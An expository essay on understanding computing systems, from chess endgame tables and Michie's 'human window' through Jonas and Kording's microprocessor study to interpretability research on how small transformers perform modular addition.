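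A program that only reads a table is still using a decision procedure, as was the clerk with the printed table. But another program compared the moves earlier, while building the table, and anyone who wants to know why a move is good has to look at that comparison.

### Block's machine that converses by lookup

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation the way an endgame table plays chess, by looking up each reply. Its makers write down every sensible typed conversation of, say, an hour, always giving the machine's side something suitable to say. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The judge would take it for a person. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because its makers did all the thinking. If so, a complete record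 of what a system says is not enough to tell whether it is intelligent, since that also depends on how it produces its answers.

A common reply is that the machine could not exist. Van Emden and Vellino say this about a similar thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese Room, which they simplify to a library of ready-made answers. They assume that the machine must respond to texts of 50 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024. Each word then takes 10 bits to specify, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰ possible texts. Most of these are nonsense, so they treat three-quarters of the 500 bits as redundant. They then divide the number of texts by four, rather than the number of bits, get 2⁴⁹⁸, and conclude that the library would need more entries than there are particles in the universe.

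This is a mistake. Redundancy of three-quarters means that a text carries a quarter of the bits, which leaves 125 bits and about 2¹²⁵ sensible texts, or 4 × 10³⁷. Nobody could store that many either, since it is some 10²³ times the number of positions in the partial eight-piece table, but it is far below the number of particles in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰. At 2.5 bits per word, the number of texts exceeds the number of particles once a conversation reaches about 107 words, which two people can exchange in a minute.

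With that correction, the argument shows that any machine that actually converses for an hour must use a more efficient method than lookup. It does not refute Block, who knew that his machine was infeasible and only needed it to be conceivable. For chess endgames, a lookup machine does exist. Van Emden and Vellino accept that a program that reads its moves from a table does no thinking, even though it plays perfectly.

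### Roycroft and the two bishops

In 1985, Michie's group tested whether a person with enough time could turn a table into knowledge, using the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Textbooks had long taught that Black could draw by placing king and knight near a corner, in a fortress that the players Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. Thompson's table showed that White can break the fortress, though winning may take up to 66 moves.

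*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) calls the test player, John Roycroft, the world's foremost endgame scholar. He studied the ending, and Michie's group later tested him. He was unable to master all of it, but they judged that he had achieved "at least partial mastery". A test of one player cannot show how much of that mastery he had before he studied the ending.

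Part of the difficulty is a phase of about 23 moves that no book describes. It comes after White has broken the fortress and before the final hunt for the knight. Black's king and knight are in the open and try to set up the same defense in another corner. White has to prevent this without capturing anything, and players can seldom say what any one of these moves achieves.

Roycroft's result led Michie and Hayes-Michie to a harder ending, two bishops against a queen, with about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of its longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the other ten, but the grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying. The researchers called such problems "ultra-complex", meaning that humans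 have no effective concepts for them and experts could not construct any without help. They hoped that machines could find suitable concepts and teach them to people.

### Four programs and the human window

Michie thought a program could play perfectly and still be understandable. He argued that any such task can be done by a range of equally correct programs, which differ in how much they store and how much they calculate. Van Emden and Vellino illustrate this with four ways to program the queen-against-rook endgame.

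| Program | Memory | Calculation | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each position in a table | Most | Least | No | Yes |
| Search every line of play to the end, using only the rules | Least | Most | Yes | No |
| Match kinds of position with moves | Moderate | Little | Yes, if the kinds make sense to players | Yes |
| Match kinds of position with subgoals, and search a few moves ahead for each | Small | Moderate | Yes | Yes, if the subgoals are few |

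A clerk could look up moves in the first program if it were printed like a telephone directory, but would have no idea what the moves were for. A chess player can check in a few minutes that the second is correct, but loses track when following it beyond a few layers of moves and replies. In the fourth, a chess expert divides the ending into stages, each with a goal such as confining the king. The search for each goal is shallow, and because the number of lines grows exponentially with depth, several shallow searches take far less computation than one deep one. Michie used the term "human window" for the range where a person can both understand a program and carry it out. He thought it was an open question, for each task, whether any program fell within the window.

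Michie's concern was practical. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators on in case anything went wrong. They could not make sense of what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working as intended, and later they intervened too late. Shapiro (1983) reports in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* that productivity fell below that of mills using the older methods. The operators would have needed to follow the program's reasoning as it ran, which requires both halves of his condition.

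Van Emden and Vellino also argue that using concepts saves money. Memory and calculation both cost money, and a program at either extreme uses an enormous amount of one to save a little of the other. The cheapest program should therefore lie somewhere in the middle, where programs use concepts. This conclusion is hasty, because a program can balance memory and calculation well and still be unreadable. The first rules that computers learned from endgame tables were like this.

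### Correct rules that nobody could read

Writing rules by hand was one way to make a program that people could understand, but it proved unreliable. The computer scientist Ivan Bratko wrote a strategy for the knight's side in rook against knight. Niblett computed a table for the ending, checked the strategy against it and found errors. Bratko's second version also had errors. The table also showed that correct play in this ending, which most players would consider simple, is hard even for masters.

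The alternative was to have a computer learn the rules from examples. Ross Quinlan's program ID3, from 1979, produces decision trees, in which the answer to each question determines the next. In Shapiro's tree for deciding whether to use an umbrella, the first question is about the weather. If it is wet, the next question is whether you are sheltered, and if you are not, the next is whether you are already soaked. For chess, an expert first supplies a list of features that a computer can check in any position. ID3 builds a tree from a small sample of positions, tests it on all the others, adds some of the positions it got wrong to the sample, and builds a new tree. It repeats this until no mistakes remain. If the full set contains every legal position, the final tree is certain to be correct.

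One of Shapiro's endings was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn one step from promotion. It has 209,718 legal positions, which the expert's features reduced to 3,196 distinct descriptions. ID3 needed only 175 examples to learn a tree that correctly classified every position as won or not won for White. Yet chess experts could not make sense of trees like this. ID3 picks each question for how well it separates the remaining examples, so neighboring questions may seem unrelated to a player. A single idea, such as a threat to attack king and pawn at once, may be spread over many branches without being named in any of them.

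In structured induction, Shapiro's remedy, people divide the problem before the computer learns anything. The expert begins with the few questions a player would ask first. In the rook ending, these concern whether Black can stop the pawn from promoting at once or delay it, for instance by a double attack or a threat of checkmate. If the computer cannot check the answer directly, the question becomes a smaller problem with its own examples and tree. The chess master Danny Kopec supplied examples for the ending. The method produced nine small trees on four levels, which together classified every position correctly. Because each tree corresponded to a named question, the program could print its reasons for a verdict in terms a player would recognize.

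Shapiro called a rule "brain-compatible" if a person could understand it and check it mentally on any example. The structured rules met this standard for an ending that, according to the chess masters he consulted, nobody could have put into rules unaided. But people had supplied the structure, so the method could make a machine's findings readable only where experts already had suitable concepts. The rules also did less than the table, since a player could use them to work out whether White could win but not how. For ultra-complex endings, Michie wanted the machine to invent the intermediate concepts as well, and his colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote two programs, DUCE and CIGOL, to do this.

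### Michie's test: does the learner improve?

A person may find a rule clear and still be unable to use it. Michie therefore proposed three standards for machine learning in 1988, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes. A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong standard if it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the ultra-strong standard if it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the same data. Most modern machine learning meets only the weak standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes the ultra-strong standard as a central goal for AI systems that do research, and adds that different scientists may need different explanations.

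Thirty years passed before anyone reported a system that met Michie's standard. Muggleton and colleagues borrowed their method from school reading tests. A participant studies a short logic program and then answers questions about what follows from it. In one example, an unnamed relation p holds between two people if the first is a parent of a parent of the second. Given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, the participant has to say whether p holds between John and Harry. It does, since p means "grandparent". Both complexity and the presence of symbols without meaningful names affected scores. In a second experiment, participants could not work out a relational concept from examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they had a learning program's definition. This meets Michie's standard, though a person can apply a definition correctly without seeing why anyone would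 group things that way.

Explanations can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of an explanation as the average score of people who had studied it minus that of people who had studied only examples. A negative result means that people would have done better without the explanation. Three trials with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) found no consistent effect, partly because adults already played it well. The researchers therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which two players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations are the same as in noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

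A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two-thirds of a winning combination with the last place still free. Your opponent can block only one of your pairs. The three-move rule is to create a single pair, which your opponent has to block, and then apply the two-move rule.

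Participants answered 15 questions, trained on 9 examples with the correct answers, and then answered rotated and reflected versions of the first 15. Half also saw MIPlain's rules during training, as text and pictures. The researchers recruited 90 people online and compared 58 whose first scores were neither very high nor very low, with 29 in each group.

For wins in two moves, people who had seen the explanations did better than those who had not (p = 0.028, the probability of so large a difference if explanations had no effect). The explanations made no difference for wins in one move, and people who had seen them got worse at wins in three moves (p = 0.005). A strict correction for testing three kinds of position would require a p-value below about 0.017, so the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. A student sample showed no clear effect, but it compared seven people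 with two.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits, much like Michie's. The first limit is on learning. They model a learner as searching through all the rules that could be built from known parts, and the number of candidates grows steeply with length. With *m* templates, *p* basic concepts and at most *j* conditions in each clause, there are *m*ⁿ*p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ candidate rules of *n* clauses. For MIPlain's four templates, two concepts and two conditions, that is about a million candidates with four clauses and about 34 billion with seven, the length of the three-move rule when written out in full. People who learn only part of such a rule may play worse than before. The second limit is on use, since a rule helps only if applying it takes less working memory than solving the problem from scratch. The one-move rule takes no less, because following it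 just means looking for a winning move.

This account fits the results, but the researchers used written answers from the same experiment to estimate how many clauses people could manage, rather than predicting the limit in advance. The same group later found that explanations given in a planned sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order.

All these explanations relied on templates that experts had written by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to have language models write the explanations instead. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test comes closest to halving the number of parts that could be faulty. A learning program found this strategy, and language models turned its rules into prose. Other language models rated the prose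 above the older templates. The researchers then compared 40 people who learned from examples alone, 62 who also read the machine-written explanations and 42 who read short explanations by an expert. They tested everyone on circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, which all call for the same strategy.

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved performance on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, the expert's explanations helped substantially with circuits and the machine-written ones did not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The expert had stated the central rule in a few words, while the language models had written longer and better organized texts. The judges had rated the explanations partly for depth and detail, and did not mark them down for being more complicated than the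 task required.

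## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Chess masters knew exactly how the endgame program chose its moves, but this did not help them. Neuroscientists do not know how a brain chooses, so they cannot check whether their methods give correct results. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried those methods on the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers already understood. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that researchers needed better brain data to test their methods, but needed tested methods to tell whether such data would be useful.

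### Lazebnik's broken radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, had proposed a similar test as a thought experiment. He owned a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, and he imagined biologists trying to repair it. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and color, and remove them one at a time. Somebody would find that the music stops without a long metal rod and name it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would find that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object instead. The two laboratories would argue until somebody discovered a switch that selects which part the radio uses. The parts are presumably aerials for different wavebands, and each laboratory would have correctly identified the one its radios needed without knowing what an aerial does.

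If one part had burned out, the biologists could find it by comparing the radio with a working one, then replace it. But if several adjustable parts were out of tune, every part and connection would look normal, and their catalog would be useless. A trained repairman could still fix the radio because he can read circuit diagrams, which give the electrical value of each part and let him recognize familiar groups of parts, such as an amplifier, in a device he has never seen. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken partly because he no longer had its diagram. He concluded that biologists needed a formal, quantitative language like that of circuit diagrams.

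### What counts as understanding the chip

Jonas and Kording did to a chip, the MOS 6502, what Lazebnik had only imagined doing to a radio. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Enthusiasts had dissolved its casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon and traced every connection. Their reconstruction was accurate enough for Jonas and Kording to simulate the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and to record the state of every transistor at every moment.

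The standard Jonas and Kording use for understanding a processor is the explanation that computer science students learn. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and reads the next. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores of one byte each, the decoder activates an arithmetic unit. This unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is built from adders for single binary digits. Those are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. At every level, an engineer can say how a module's output depends on its input. Because this explanation was already known, Jonas and Kording could judge how close each method came to it. They also mention Lazebnik's standard, which was the ability to repair a system. Other standards they mention are Marr's levels and the ability to replace a part with an artificial one that does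 the same job.

### Seven analyses of a known machine

The researchers began with the wiring diagram, which neuroscientists would love to have for a brain. An algorithm designed to find types of nerve cell sorted the transistors around three registers by how they were connected. One of the resulting groups stored digits between ticks of the chip's clock, two others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. These groups reflect the design, although physically the chip has only one type of transistor. But nobody could tell from them that the chip fetches and decodes instructions. The full diagram is enough to simulate the chip and predict everything it does, but like a complete list of a neural network's weights, it doesn't identify the parts that matter.

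Next, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) A researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might have concluded that some of its parts were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

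Such a transistor could be part of the adder. Suppose it helps carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, and that forcing it on makes this carry always 0. The chip will still add 3 and 4 correctly, because 0011 + 0100 = 0111 involves no carry there. But 8 + 8, or 1000 + 1000, will come to 0 instead of 16. If *Donkey Kong* adds 8 and 8 before drawing its first picture and the other games never do a sum that needs that carry, only *Donkey Kong* will fail. The transistor still has the same job in every game. If a programmer changed one of the 8s to a 7, *Donkey Kong* would start without it. The experiment lets us predict what happens to these three games when the transistor fails, but not what would happen to a fourth. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

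Neuroscientists also characterize a nerve cell by what makes it fire. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a firing, and compared every transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. A few transistors' firing rates varied strongly with brightness, and some clearly peaked at a particular level. The five they plotted have no direct role in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arises because the game uses different transistors at different stages and also happens to draw brighter or darker things at those stages. The correlation is real, but it doesn't show that the transistors help set the brightness, just as a probe can read a carry from a layer that never computes one.

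Jonas and Kording then looked for correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors switched independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Recordings from nerve cells show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope to use it to learn how the cells interact. The chip's transistors also produce it, even though they interact in very simple ways, so the pattern reveals little about the mechanism behind it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, which were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording used these averages to infer which regions influence which, some of the answers were wrong. In *Pitfall*, for example, the analysis missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results,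 on the registers.

Finally, Jonas and Kording summarized the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six signals, a number they chose by hand because it gave the clearest results. They compared these with 25 signals that engineers know the chip uses. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another showed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. So the method had found signals that matter to how the chip works. But any program needs the clock, and knowing when the chip reads from memory does not explain what it does with the data. They also recognized the signals only because they had a list of known ones to check them against, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

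### Objections to the comparison

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, in the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and their connections change whenever an animal learns. A chip runs any program on the same hardware, but Sejnowski says that in a brain the software is the hardware. Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to study, since it is small, has one kind of part and always responds in the same way. Their reply works well for spare circuits, which would hide the effects of damage, but less well for specialization. If evolution has devoted part of a brain to recognizing faces, damage there may reveal its role in a way that damage to a general-purpose adder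 could not.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object to how the study used the games. Each "behavior" was ten seconds of a game starting up with nobody playing, and no analysis tested a hypothesis about what the chip had to accomplish. They say an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the games being played, including how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip makes this happen. Jonas and Kording admit that their simulation was too slow for anyone to play. Still, studying the play would teach the engineer more about the game's program than about the chip, and a chip of quite different design could run the same games. To explain why the gorilla throws a barrel at a given moment, she would also need to understand the program, which is stored outside the processor.

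Better hypotheses would probably have helped more than better games. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders had they known the chip contained any. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests setting the inputs of a small circuit and recording its output. An adder for single binary digits has three inputs (two digits and a carry), so eight trials would reveal everything it does. A researcher could then work up to larger modules, using the wiring diagram to fit them together. She would still need to know where one module ends and the next begins, and Benster concedes that nobody knows whether a brain has such modules.

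Damaging several parts at once can also reveal more than damaging them one at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a network of 19 units to play *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random moves. Removing one output unit did almost no harm, but removing only that unit's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. This unit makes the network do nothing. An input keeps activating it, and its connection to itself suppresses it. Without that connection, the network freezes and gets shot. Removing the input as well restores normal play. Fakhar and Hilgetag identified the parts worth studying by removing many different combinations and averaging how much each part added to the score. These averages don't show what the parts compute, so the researchers still had to work out the mechanism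 by watching those parts.

### Networks with a planted procedure

Artificial networks might be a fairer test than a chip because they are more like brains. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) recommends them, but acknowledges that people do not fully understand these networks either. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network that follows a procedure they chose, then checking whether a method, or another person, can find that procedure.

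A trading firm did this as a puzzle in early 2025. According to Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the firm published every weight of a network with about 2,500 layers of connections, which answered 0 to almost anything typed into it. A student named Alex soon understood the end of the network. It checked whether sixteen numbers all matched sixteen fixed targets. For each number *v* and target *x* it computed

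R(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2R(*v* − *x*) + R(*v* − *x* + 1),

where R replaces negative numbers with 0. For whole numbers this is 1 if *v* equals *x* and 0 otherwise. The network added the sixteen results and subtracted 15, so only a perfect match gave 1.

For days he could not work out the rest of the network. He traced connections by hand, merged redundant units until about 2 million had become 75,000, and ran automatic solvers on what remained, without success. Then he asked what a person designing a puzzle would hide. A function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse seemed likely, and the widths of the layers repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a standard procedure for turning text into a number. He tried several, and one called MD5 matched. With that hypothesis he could match units to the steps of MD5, and he found an error for long inputs that the makers had not noticed.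 Jonas and Kording would have predicted this, since a good guess about the design was easy to test but hard to extract from the data. But Alex could guess because the network had a designer, and a trained network has no designer whose intentions might reveal its procedure.

Other planted tests use transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how researchers make them. They write a short program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer, and a compiler turns it into weights. Then they train a new transformer to follow the same steps, so that its weights look more like those of an ordinary network. This does not always work, and only 8 of 30 candidates passed the benchmark's check. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two compiled programs that both detect an *a* followed by a *b*. One applies a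 single rule to the pair, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter was *a* and whether the current one is *b*, then combines the answers. Their outputs match at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters, so only a method that looks inside could tell them apart.

To explain a behavior of a network, researchers often identify a circuit, the set of connections they believe produces it. They test the circuit by keeping its connections and replacing the signals on all the others. The closer the output stays to the original, the higher the circuit's "faithfulness" score, but the score doesn't measure whether the steps are the same. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten networks with planted circuits and made altered circuits of the same size by swapping some components. They then checked whether the circuit that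 better reproduced the network's answers to new inputs also scored higher.

When Geng and colleagues took the replacement signals from other inputs, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3% of comparisons between a planted circuit and an altered one. When they used zeros, this error rate rose above 70% for two of the networks. In one of those, the circuits wrongly ranked higher agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits ranked below them. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacements, which feed the remaining parts signals they would not normally receive, much as a transistor stuck on does to its neighbors. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that they selected. Their test probably understates the difficulty, because a circuit can reproduce all of a network's answers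 by different steps.

Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding what a network represents, have also done poorly in tests where researchers already know the features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by adding together a few items from a long list of "features", each of which researchers hope stands for one thing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the best recovered 99.9%. In *A Dominant Diffuse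 Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 fits on another set of known features and never recovered the full set, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect.

These experiments planted features in made-up data, not a procedure in a working network, but Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem in a real language model. They kept important parts of the autoencoders at or near random values, and the resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training. A researcher who relied on that score could easily mistake nearly random features for the network's own.

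Nobody knows in advance what procedure a trained network has learned, so researchers have to propose one and then alter the network's activations to see whether it behaves as the proposal predicts. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used such interventions on small transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks, and often recovered a short, human-readable program.

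## A small network that adds by rotating around a circle

The best-known procedure recovered from a trained network is a way of adding two numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on examples of addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 plus 20 is 7. The network developed its own procedure during training, and the researchers worked it out from the weights and activations.

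### Adding on a clock face

A clock adds modulo 12. At nine o'clock the hour hand is 270° clockwise from the top, and five more hours turn it another 150°. The total is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2. The same method works modulo 113 on a clock with 113 hours.

A network has no hands to turn, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combine two angles with the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

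cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 270° and 150°, the first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.87. The only angle on the circle with both that cosine and that sine is 60°.

The network then has to choose among 113 possible answers. It gives each candidate *c* a score, and the highest score wins. For a single circle the score is

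cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where 2π is a full turn and *k*, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so the cosine is 1, its highest possible value. Every wrong answer scores less.

One frequency would be enough if the network calculated exactly. But with *k* = 1, the right answer scores only about 0.0015 higher than the number next to it, so a slight inaccuracy could reverse their order. With *k* = 50, neighboring numbers lie almost on opposite sides of the circle, and the difference grows to about 1.94. But the answer 52 places away then scores only 0.0015 lower than the right one, because 50 × 52 is one more than a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, every frequency has a wrong answer that scores this close to the right one. The network therefore adds the scores from several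 frequencies, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. If the five frequencies it relies on counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### How the researchers recovered it

There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did poorly on the rest, as if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking". The improvement shows that the network was no longer just looking up sums it had seen, but not what it was doing instead.

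The activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased, which was the first clue. Six frequencies stood out in the first layer, but later layers made significant use of only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights leading from the 512 units in the network's main calculating layer to the scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at these five frequencies. For one of these waves, the researchers worked out how the units' combined output depended on the inputs and got 44.6 cos *x* cos *y* − 43.6 sin *x* sin *y*, where *x* and *y* are the angles for the two inputs. By the addition formula for cosines, that is very nearly 44 cos(*x* + *y*). They found close matches for the other nine waves too.

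Waves alone would be weak evidence, since the Atari chip also had transistors that fired in step with the screen's brightness without helping to set it. Nanda and colleagues therefore altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply raised the network's error. When they kept only those five, the error fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 units with simple formulas in the sine and cosine of a single frequency, and accuracy did not change. Deleting the ten waves from the units' activations made the network worse than random guessing.

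They also used the explanation to study earlier stages of training, measuring how much the five frequencies contributed at each stage. They found that the rotation procedure had been growing for thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came when training, which penalized large weights, removed the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later account by Varma and colleagues, in which memorizing and rotating compete and the penalty favors the more efficient of the two. It notes that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorizing.

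Researchers have since used the explanation to make failed networks work, which is strong evidence of understanding by the standard of repair. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied simpler networks that got only 0.4% of sums right because their training data contained so many wrong answers. Their weights still formed waves, though nearly square ones. The researchers used the starting position of each wave to build an idealized network, which got 95.8% right.

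### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues had not shown how the 512 units did the multiplications in the addition formula. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a network can add without these multiplications. They called the procedure described above the "clock" and the alternative the "pizza", because it works inside the circle instead of on its rim.

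The pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock, the right answer. For 11 and 3, the halfway point lies in the direction of 1, and doubling gives 2 again. All pairs that add up to 2 have their halfway points on the line through 1 and 7, so the network only has to determine which line the halfway point is on.

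The procedure fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The sum of 10 and 4 is 2, and the sum of 11 and 5 is 4, but both halfway points are at the center of the clock, and every line passes through the center. With an odd number of hours, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite. For a single circle, the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, where *p* is the number of hours. This factor is close to 0 when the inputs are nearly opposite, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others.

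Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart in networks that added modulo 59. One network had a fixed attention layer, which controls how a transformer combines information from different inputs. When they isolated one of this network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. A standard transformer, whose attention layer could vary, matched the clock formula better. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure at once, and others used arrangements that were not circles.

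Networks that learn the same sums can therefore learn different procedures, as the three clerks did, so an explanation of one network may not apply to others trained on the same task.

The pizza account did not explain how the network doubles an angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step. Each unit responds most strongly to halfway points in one direction and outputs 0 for points on the opposite side. The weights after it form a wave whose starting position is twice the angle of that direction. Adding up the units' contributions works like estimating the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles, one per unit. The total would be exactly proportional to the cosine the network needs if there were infinitely many evenly spaced units, and with a few hundred the error was between 3% and 5%. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more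 networks and found that about two-thirds of all 151 fitted the pattern cleanly, so even a good explanation of one network may not apply to a similar one.

### One procedure or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure. It compares this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

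Because 113 is prime, it has no exact groups of this kind, but each frequency picks out an approximate one. With *k* = 50, the highest scores go to the right answer and the numbers 52 and 9 places to either side of it. With *k* = 1, they go to the right answer and its immediate neighbors. Only the right answer scores high with both frequencies. Mathematicians call the exact kind of group a coset, so McCracken and colleagues call these groups "approximate cosets". Their theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They confirmed this for networks of several designs and for both prime and composite moduli.

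Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They prove that if the units in the first calculating layer treat the two inputs symmetrically, their combined activations must form either a disc, as in the pizza, or a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. They examined hundreds of trained networks and found discs in the standard transformers that were supposed to be clocks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. If this is right, the 2023 account was correct about the circles, the frequencies and the final scores, but mistaken about how the network combines the two angles.

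In 2026, researchers turned to why training produces this procedure. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes simpler networks, in which every unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies that compete during training. The winner is the frequency that happens to start out strong and well aligned with the weights that follow. If the same holds for the transformer, it uses 14 and 35 instead of, say, 15 and 36 only because of how its weights were randomly set at the start. Each unit's signal is noisy, but the noise cancels when enough units are combined. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes from the start that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Waves can represent modular addition, but that does not explain why training finds them. The answer may be quite general, because *A Mechanistic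 Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. A behaviorally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network. An explanatorily faithful one, to the extent that it is faithful, also has intermediate results that closely match the network's activations at each layer. If the network adds perfectly, then adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 when the total is 113 or more is a behaviorally faithful explanation, but no step in the network corresponds to that subtraction.

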